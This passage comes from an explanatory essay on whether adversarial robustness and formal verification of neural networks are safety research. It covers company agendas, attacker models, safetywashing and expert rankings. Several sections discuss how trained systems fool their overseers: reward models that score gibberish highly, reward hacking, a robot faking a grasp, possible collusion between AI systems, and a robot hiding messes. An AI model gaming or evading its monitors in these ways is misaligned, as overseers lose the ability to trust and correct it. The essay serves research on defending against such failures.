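Robustness came third, with ten papers, or one in eight. Some of the ten may not be about attacks, because the category also covers systems that learn a misleading pattern and fail when it no longer holds. For example, a car that has learned to stop for red octagons may drive past a stop sign of another colour or shape.

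Safety by design, the category that includes formal proofs about AI systems, had only two papers. Even that count may overstate the companies' interest in proofs, because the category also covers agent foundations, which tries to define ideas such as agency and optimisation precisely, and whole brain emulation, which would model an AI closely on the human brain.

The count could also have missed relevant work. The study included Google Brain's papers only from April 2023, when Brain merged with DeepMind, although Brain had been a centre of research on adversarial examples. The title search could overlook technical papers that did not use the usual safety terms. Each paper went into a single category, so a proof about robustness might have been placed among the ten robustness papers. An earlier version of the study omitted some papers because of bugs in the program, but the figures here come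 from the corrected version of September 2024.

A more serious limitation is that companies keep some of their research private. Delaney and colleagues think this is especially likely for robustness, because details of a defence can help attackers get past it. They therefore also considered what companies gain from each kind of work. Robustness protects a company's reputation and lets it sell AI for more demanding uses, such as surgical robots and driverless cars, where regulators may insist on strong evidence. Companies gain much less from safety by design, which is unlikely to make current products more useful while adding computing power still improves them. Delaney and colleagues expected it to progress slowly without support from governments, philanthropists or universities.

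The count also ends before much of the language model work described in the previous section. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers and Google DeepMind's training against prompt injection date from 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-Red dates from 2026. All three concern adversarial inputs, so robustness may make up a larger share of the research today, but none involves proofs about a network.

### The current agendas

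The companies' recent plans treat robustness and proof very differently.

| Document | Robustness to attacks | Proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research directions, 2025 | A main heading | No heading |
| Google DeepMind's approach to AGI safety, 2025 | Part of the plans against misuse and misalignment | A possible future form of evidence |
| OpenAI's fellowship, April 2026 | Robustness is a priority area | Not among the areas named |
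| Anthropic's roadmap, May 2026 | Red-teaming and jailbreak safeguards | Proofs of which model answered, under security |

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* gives two reasons for including a heading on adversarial robustness. Users may try to jailbreak a chatbot, and a sophisticated AI may try to get past a weaker AI monitoring it. The second reason links robustness to misalignment, in which an AI knowingly acts against its developer's intentions. If companies rely on AI monitors to catch such behaviour, an input that fools the monitor is an adversarial example even when no human attacker is involved.

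Anthropic asks in particular for jailbreak tests that measure whether answers would help someone do harm, since a model can agree to a dangerous request and then give useless instructions. It also asks for defences that respond to an attacker's earlier behaviour, whereas most current defences stay the same after release. The list is a selection of topics that staff consider promising, so the lack of a heading for proofs does not mean that Anthropic has rejected them.

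Google DeepMind's plan includes robustness under both misuse and misalignment. To prevent misuse, developers train a model to refuse harmful requests and must also make it resistant to jailbreaks. To address misalignment, people first need a reliable way to judge the model's behaviour. Robust training, with methods such as automated adversarial training, then extends good behaviour to inputs unlike those in ordinary training.

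The plan also uses testing methods from research on adversarial examples. When DeepMind's testers try to defeat a safeguard, they may be told exactly how it works or given a deliberately weakened version, to make up for the greater effort a real attacker might put in. The plan's examples of successful stress tests include a 2018 result in which image classifier defences that relied on hidden gradients were defeated, which serves as a warning to anyone testing whether an AI system is aligned.

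DeepMind discusses proofs under safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. It thinks a proof that "the AI system will not do X", covering all possible inputs, would make an especially strong safety case. It considers such proofs feasible only for small networks at present, but suggests that verifying parts of a larger system might be attainable. Elsewhere it lists formal methods among several research bets that could succeed over a longer period.

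Timing explains much of this classification. DeepMind considers it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so it prioritizes measures that developers can quickly add to their current methods. For a large language model, they can do this with adversarial training but not with formal verification. The ranking could change if DeepMind expected to have more time or verification methods improved quickly.

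In a call for applications to its Safety Fellowship, OpenAI (2026) names robustness as a priority area alongside safety evaluation, ethics, oversight of agents and severe misuse, among others. MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team*, which describes projects that OpenAI staff supervise for a research training programme, lists adversarial robustness with oversight, control, interpretability and security. Neither list mentions formal verification. OpenAI thus still uses the classification from its 2017 post, although in practice its focus has moved from altered images to jailbreaks and prompt injections.

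Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (version of May 5, 2026) contains the most detailed commitments. It has four parts: security, which protects the models from theft and tampering; safeguards, which prevent dangerous use; alignment, which keeps the models themselves from causing harm; and policy. Resistance to jailbreaks comes under safeguards, while the 2025 research directions had also linked adversarial robustness to misaligned AI. One of Anthropic's goals for January 1, 2027 is an internal, probably largely automated method of attacking its own systems that outperforms the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic says it cannot promise a particular level of protection against future attackers, because they keep adapting.

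The roadmap mentions proof only in connection with "provable inference", the security project behind FlashProve, which is used to prove which model wrote an answer. Someone searching company plans for "verification" or "provable" can easily mistake such projects for a revival of DeepMind's 2019 programme.

Specialists in AI security also see a use for proofs, mainly to restrict what AI systems can do. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with more than twenty leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields, and ranked formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. The aim is to rule out specific dangerous actions, such as sending protected data out of a system without permission. Developers might do this by verifying the ordinary software around a model instead of the model itself. One author co-founded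 a company that sells oversight tools for AI agents, and the paper discloses that the recommendation could expand that company's market. Gekker and colleagues had independent reviewers check the work with such conflicts in mind.

### Regulators and aviation

The European Union's AI Act gives companies another reason to test for adversarial examples. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to be suitably accurate, robust and secure, and it lists adversarial examples among the attacks that developers must address where appropriate. It does not set a value of ε or require a formal proof, so a company can try to comply through testing and other safeguards.

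As passed in 2024, the Act set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for systems in sensitive areas such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval. Separate rules, in effect since August 2025, require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial testing, a kind of robustness work that AI companies already do.

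Aviation creates more demand for proofs because regulators expect strong evidence before they certify aircraft software. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has worked with Daedalean, a Swiss company that developed AI for pilots, to study how to assure neural networks. In 2023 the agency published a report with the aerospace manufacturer Collins Aerospace on how formal methods could help with this. SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, began work in 2019 on a joint standard for machine learning, with engineers from companies such as Airbus and Thales.

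These companies often have an easier verification problem than chatbot developers. An aircraft network can be as small and precisely specified as the ACAS Xu networks and can stay unchanged for years after certification. In aviation, a proof can be part of the usual case for approving a product, whether or not anyone calls the work AI safety research.

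## The argument that robustness and verification are safety research

The label a company puts on its research does not settle whether the research makes AI safer. The argument that work on robustness and verification does so has five premises:

1. Neural networks have failures that average-case testing misses.
2. In some uses, a single failure of this kind is very costly.
3. Worst-case search and proof find these failures, or rule them out, better than ordinary tests do.
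4. Progress on benchmarks with small perturbations carries over to the failures that matter.
5. The work reduces risk by more than ordinary product development would.

Robustness and verification work is useful if networks have rare, serious failures that only search or proof can deal with. Most engineering is useful too, so the work counts as safety research only if it also lowers risk by more than companies would anyway to make products that sell. The premise about small perturbations matters because so many published results concern them.

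### Failures that ordinary tests miss

Few researchers would dispute that neural networks fail in ways that average-case testing misses. Deliberate searches have found such failures in maze-navigating agents, Go programs and chat models. FAR.AI, a nonprofit whose researchers took part in the Go work, wrote in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that it knew of no machine learning system with a non-trivial task that had ever withstood a well-resourced attack.

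Ordinary tests do reveal some failures, though, and an attacker can use those too. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered images until the network gets one wrong. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attacks, but it still misclassified 12.7 percent of unaltered images. An attacker who submitted eight random images would therefore have a two-in-three chance of at least one error, without calculating a perturbation.

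How much harm a failure does depends on the system around the network. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) cites Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as reminders of how hard it is to make powerful technologies safe. Chongli Qin, a DeepMind researcher, gives the example of a self-driving car whose classifier misreads what is in front of it. But Gilmer and colleagues point out that stop signs also blow over in the wind, so carmakers have to design cars that can handle a missing sign anyway.

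The premise is strongest when a wrong output directly causes irreversible harm, as when an assistant sends someone's private data to a stranger. FAR.AI has a higher threshold for concern. It would tolerate attackers who can trick an AI into giving them 10 percent more in a trade, but worries about exploits that could cause a catastrophe.

Search is better than ordinary testing at finding such failures. In his interview with Wiblin and Harris, Pushmeet Kohli compared search to an adaptive exam, in which each question depends on the previous answer, so the examiner finds a candidate's weak points sooner.

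A failed attack is weak evidence that a defence works, so Gilmer and colleagues suggest a check for bad tests. If a defence seems to do better against an attacker who knows more about it, someone ran the stronger attack badly, because that attacker could always copy the weaker one. Only a proof can rule out failures altogether, and existing proofs cover small networks, or larger ones with very small perturbation sets.

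### What real attackers do

Gilmer and colleagues, four researchers at Google Brain and one at Princeton, mainly challenged the premise about small perturbations. They sorted attackers by what each was allowed to send to a network, and looked for a real product or service that matched each type.

| What the attacker may send | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, with changes that nobody can see | None found |
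| A given input, with any changes that keep its content | A pirated stream of a boxing match that has to get past a copyright filter |
| Anything that does not look or sound suspicious | A disguise that fools a face recognition system while guards watch |
| Anything that carries a certain content | Spam and malware |
| Anything at all | An attempt to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

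None of these attackers needs to make invisible changes, though doing so might help some of them. People who watch a pirated boxing match put up with a cropped picture or a wide border, and some pirates film a television screen. A spammer can build an image from scratch, so there is no original to stay close to. Malware authors can rewrite their code in any way that leaves it working.

The usual example in the research of the time was a stop sign altered slightly so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues respond with a photograph of a stop sign lying on the ground. Knocking a sign over or putting a bag over it takes no knowledge of machine learning, works in any light and from any angle, and always succeeds.

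Gilmer and colleagues also tested whether robustness to small changes helps against a less restricted attacker. They used the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Many researchers had tried to break it within that limit and failed. When Gilmer's team changed only the background pixels, by any amount, the digit stayed easy to read but accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled the network, and an attacker who knew nothing about the network needed a median of six tries.

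Robustness to the wrong attack can even be a bad bargain. Suppose attackers send a share q of all the images that a network sees. Its overall accuracy is then

(1 − q) · (accuracy on ordinary images) + q · (robust accuracy)

In RobustBench's CIFAR-10 results, an ordinary network classifies 94.78 percent of ordinary images correctly and none under attack, while a network trained with the 2017 method of Mądry and colleagues scores 87.14 and 44.04 percent. The robust network is more accurate overall only if more than 14.8 percent of images are attacked and the attackers keep to the permitted changes. If they use a method that defeats both networks, the robust one makes more mistakes because it is less accurate on ordinary images. Newer training methods have reduced this loss of accuracy but not eliminated it.

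### Small perturbations as a test case

Ian Goodfellow co-authored the 2018 critique. According to that paper, he, Shlens and Szegedy had meant small perturbations as an easily evaluated toy problem, and had hoped that a solution would generalise. By 2018 the best defences worked by training on the benchmark's own measure, and their robustness did not seem to extend to other kinds of attack. Goodfellow still thought the research was worthwhile as basic science that might later have uses in security.

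Defenders of the test case do have logic on their side. An attacker who may change a picture in any way that keeps its content may also choose to change it only slightly. The worst-case margin over the larger set can therefore never exceed the worst-case margin over the smaller one:

m*(larger set) ≤ m*(smaller set)

A network that fails on small changes to its input also fails against an attacker with fewer restrictions. This is a good reason to solve the problem of small changes first, but solving it is not enough, because a network that withstands small changes may still fail against the less restricted attacker.

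The small problem is also convenient because a program can grade the attacks without a human judge. In *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* (2022), Hendrycks and a co-author add that gradient attacks on images are stronger than attacks on text. They want defenders to practise against the strongest attacks available, because attacks will get stronger as models improve.

Researchers have not yet solved the problem of adversarial examples even for image classifiers. In a talk called *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini describes a defence published at a top computer security conference. Following the gradient that should have raised the loss made the network more accurate, so Carlini changed one character of the code to follow it in the opposite direction. This attack reduced the network's accuracy from 92 percent on ordinary images to about 5 percent. Researchers know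 more about testing image classifiers than about any other problem in the field, so if they still publish defences that fail this easily, claims about newer kinds of system deserve more suspicion.

So far, mostly the method of testing has carried over from images to language models. Teams that defend language models now know from image research that fixed attacks make a defence look stronger than it is. The defences themselves have transferred less well. Hendrycks and a co-author include among the criticisms of the field that little knowledge seems to pass between work on images and work on text. A higher score on CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot or a car has become safer.

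### Safety gains and better products

A safety benchmark can improve simply because models have become more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, call it safetywashing when somebody presents such an improvement as progress on safety. They measured how far common safety benchmarks are open to this:

1. Collect the scores of many models on ordinary capability tests, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, and put the tests on a common scale.
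2. Find the weighted sum of these scores along which the models differ most. This is each model's capabilities score.
3. Rank the models by capabilities score, then rank them again by a safety benchmark, with the safest first.
4. Calculate how closely the two rankings agree.

For the last step they used Spearman's correlation. With n models and no ties, it is

1 − 6 · (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n · (n² − 1))

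If four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on capabilities and 1, 2, 4, 3 on safety, the squared differences in rank sum to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 80 percent. Identical rankings give 100 percent, and opposite rankings give −100 percent.

The study used 12 capability tests and 26 chat models, and its single capabilities score accounted for about 71 percent of the variation between the models. For image classifiers, it measured capability by accuracy on ImageNet.

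| Robustness benchmark | What it contains | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that are hard to classify | 97.9% |
| ANLI | Language questions written to fool older models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Language questions with typos, swapped words and paraphrases | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | The same idea with stronger attacks | 45.8% |
| Human jailbreaks | 1,405 prompt templates collected from real use | −31.4% |
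| GCG | Jailbreaks made by gradient-guided search | −28.4% |
| TAP | Jailbreaks written by a language model | −42.8% |
| Projected gradient descent | ImageNet images attacked at ε = 8/255 | −41.8% |

For comparison, the capability tests correlate with one another at 67.5 percent on average. ImageNet-A therefore measures nearly the same thing as ordinary accuracy, and a company could raise its score just by training a better classifier. On jailbreaks and gradient attacks, the more capable models were if anything slightly easier to fool, so work that solves those problems adds something that ordinary progress was not providing.

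The study used ready-made jailbreaks that were not adapted to each model, so they are a mild test of the worst case. Ren and colleagues say that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good, and a company could in principle improve a score unrelated to any real harm. The correlations date from 2024, before companies trained heavily against jailbreaks and prompt injections, and could look different today. Dan Hendrycks, a co-author, had already argued that adversarial robustness is a safety problem. The study did not cover formal verification.

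Kohli's view makes separating safety work from building AI look misguided. He told Wiblin and Harris that safety work, which many people see as a burden on AI development, is more like wearing a seatbelt on a drive around the world. The belt hardly matters over one kilometre, but over the whole distance it makes a real difference to whether the driver arrives safely. If the chance of a serious crash were one in a million per kilometre, it would be about 4 percent over 40,000 kilometres. Kohli also agreed with Wiblin's comparison to bridges, whose builders don't leave it to a separate team of specialists to stop them falling down.

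Kohli's view is compatible with the correlations, since robustness can be essential to AI that works even if larger models don't automatically become more robust. But if Kohli is right, a company that wants working products has to do much of this research anyway, which weakens the claim that the research goes beyond ordinary product development. Delaney and colleagues also see no clear boundary between safety and capabilities research. Their example is training on human feedback, which researchers first developed as a safety technique but which also made chatbots more helpful.

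The case for calling robustness and verification work safety research is stronger when a failure would harm people other than the company's customers, because the market then gives the company less reason to prevent it. A company whose agent leaks its customers' data will lose those customers, so it has a strong commercial reason to prevent the leak. But the victims of a chemical weapon made with a model's help may never have used the product.

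Research can also get the safety label for reasons that have little to do with this argument. Ren and colleagues describe three: a well-known safety team did the work, a company wants to look responsible, or an applicant wants a grant.

### Networks that oversee other networks

The argument so far has assumed a human attacker. Another version needs none, and it is the main reason some safety researchers care about robustness at all. It goes roughly like this:

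1. People cannot check everything an advanced AI does, so developers use other networks to help train or monitor it.
2. These helper networks have adversarial examples, as other networks do.
3. Training pushes the main system towards whatever the helper scores highly, including the helper's mistakes.
4. The main system may therefore learn to satisfy the helper instead of doing what people want.
5. Making helpers harder to fool is then part of making the main system safe.

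The most common helper is a reward model, a network trained on people's judgements to predict how good they would find an answer. Write its score as

score = true quality + error

The errors in the scores may be small for typical answers, with the best answers scoring highest. But if one possible answer in a billion is worthless and its score has a huge positive error, a test on a few thousand answers will almost certainly miss it, while a training process that keeps searching for higher scores may find it. Gilmer and colleagues treat adversarial examples in general as a case of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being useful once people make it a target.

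In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, FAR.AI used its own judgement to rate the danger for several kinds of helper.

| Role of the helper network | Main system's ability to exploit it | Main system's incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Medium | High | High |
| AI assistance for human judges, for example through debate | Medium | High | High |
| Source of examples to imitate | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
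| Tool for auditing the finished system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

An auditing tool is safer because the main system gets no reward for fooling it. That protection weakens if developers respond to a failed audit by adjusting the training and repeating the audit. An expensive system would then go through several audits, and the version that finally passes may be one the tool misreads.

There is good evidence for the most important steps in the argument. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* that leading reward models can score gibberish above answers written by GPT-5, although random text scores low. Systems can also learn to fool people in training. FAR.AI cites a robot that learned to look as if it had grasped an object without holding it. The main system does not have to be cleverer than its overseer to fool it, since the programs that beat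 a superhuman Go AI had far less training than it did.

Robustness methods seem to help overseers too. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that adversarially trained reward models produced better language models. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained one model to search for a reward model's errors and another to recognise when an answer exploits them. The second model reduced the reward for suspicious answers. A model that had learned to game coding tasks also became more inclined to flatter users, and a detector trained in one area helped to suppress exploits in others.

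Some steps in this argument can be challenged. Developers normally penalise a model for moving far from its starting point during training, which should keep it away from gibberish. Zhang, Huo and colleagues ran their search without that penalty, so their results show what text a reward model can score highly, but not how often normal training would produce it. Developers can also keep collecting human judgements and use them to correct the reward model, as long as people notice its mistakes in time. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train the language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. These methods do not help with monitors, or with schemes in which one AI judges another's work because no person can.

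Hendrycks and his co-author also record a more pessimistic objection, without endorsing it. Two sufficiently intelligent systems might collude, and then it would not matter how hard the overseer is to fool.

FAR.AI accepts the argument but does not prioritize robustness. It prefers to develop alignment methods that work even when the helper AI systems are flawed, because thousands of papers on robustness have brought only modest progress. In 2023 it estimated a 20 percent chance that researchers would solve robustness before AI transforms society, a 45 percent chance that they would solve it afterwards, and a 35 percent chance that they never would.

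The argument from overseers also gives little support to small-perturbation benchmarks in themselves. A model in training can produce any text, so its overseer faces something much closer to the unrestricted attacker that Gilmer and colleagues describe.

### Reliable pursuit of the wrong aim

If all of this work succeeded, the resulting system would behave the same way under attack as it normally does, and that behavior might still be bad. Amodei and colleagues imagined an office-cleaning robot that covers up messes. A perfectly robust version would do so in any office, in any light, and even when someone tried to confuse it. A proof would not help either, because it only shows that a system meets its specification, and a robot that hides messes would meet the specification "the office looks tidy."

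This is the main objection from researchers who work on alignment, and those who promote robustness mostly accept the distinction behind it. Hendrycks and a co-author define alignment as reducing the hazards of models that pursue wrong goals, and robustness as reducing vulnerability to hazards from any other source. Qin, who worked at DeepMind on making networks meet specifications, says that developers' measures of success "will always be flawed" and describes progress as a cycle of finding a flaw, adding it to the measure and training again.

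One reply is that nobody claimed robustness was enough to make AI safe. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), also from FAR.AI, calls robustness necessary but not sufficient for safe use of AI where adversaries are present. A system with good aims is not safe if any stranger can redirect it, so it needs both good aims and robustness.

Another reply is that robustness methods can enforce aims that are missing from the training data. Qin describes a classifier that detects smiles in photographs. Its accuracy differed by 33 percentage points between two groups with different skin tones. Adversarial training that varied skin tone instead of making small changes to pixels cut the gap to 3.8 points. For this to work, the developers had to know in advance that skin tone should make no difference.

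Hendrycks and a co-author make the boldest claim, that a fully robust model of human values should be safe for another AI to optimise. If "robust" means that the model never departs from what people value, however hard an optimiser searches for errors, the claim is true almost by definition, but it assumes the alignment problem is already solved. If "robust" means only that small or malicious changes to the input do not alter the model's outputs, a model with mistaken values could still count as robust. Robustness protects an aim that developers have already specified, and finding the right aim is a separate problem.

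### How researchers rank the work

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to compare these topics with other work on AI reliability and security. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 rated at least one of 105 areas between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents rated an area's importance from 1 to 5 by how strongly they agreed that solving it would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. They rated tractability by whether $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. The researchers multiplied the two averages to score each area's promise, and ranked the 76 areas that had enough ratings.

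| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Rank | People who rated it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and monitoring of language model agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 4 | 9 |
| Adversarial training for more robust alignment | 3.80 | 3.60 | 13.68 | 42 | 5 |
| Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 3.92 | 3.33 | 13.06 | 45 | 12 |
| Defending against jailbreaks and prompt injections | 3.75 | 3.25 | 12.19 | 51 | 4 |
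| Formal verification of AI systems | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11.80 | 54 | 11 |
| Adversarial robustness to perturbations | 3.25 | 3.00 | 9.75 | 65 | 4 |

Small-perturbation work ranks near the bottom, while oversight, which depends on robust monitors if the argument from AI overseers is right, ranks near the top. The samples are too small for these rankings to be strong evidence. Only four people rated robustness to perturbations, and if one of them had rated its importance two points higher, its promise would have risen to 11.25 and its rank to about 56. Robustness in vision systems got too few ratings to appear at all. The experts disagreed more about verifiable architectures than about any other area. Some rated it very highly and others saw little in it, which produced a middling average.

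Another $10 million will not go far on a problem that many researchers have already worked on for a decade, however important it is. Hendrycks and his co-author gave adversarial robustness their highest rating for importance and their lowest for neglectedness. They saw more room for work on large models, which academics often lack the computing power to study, and on unforeseen attacks.
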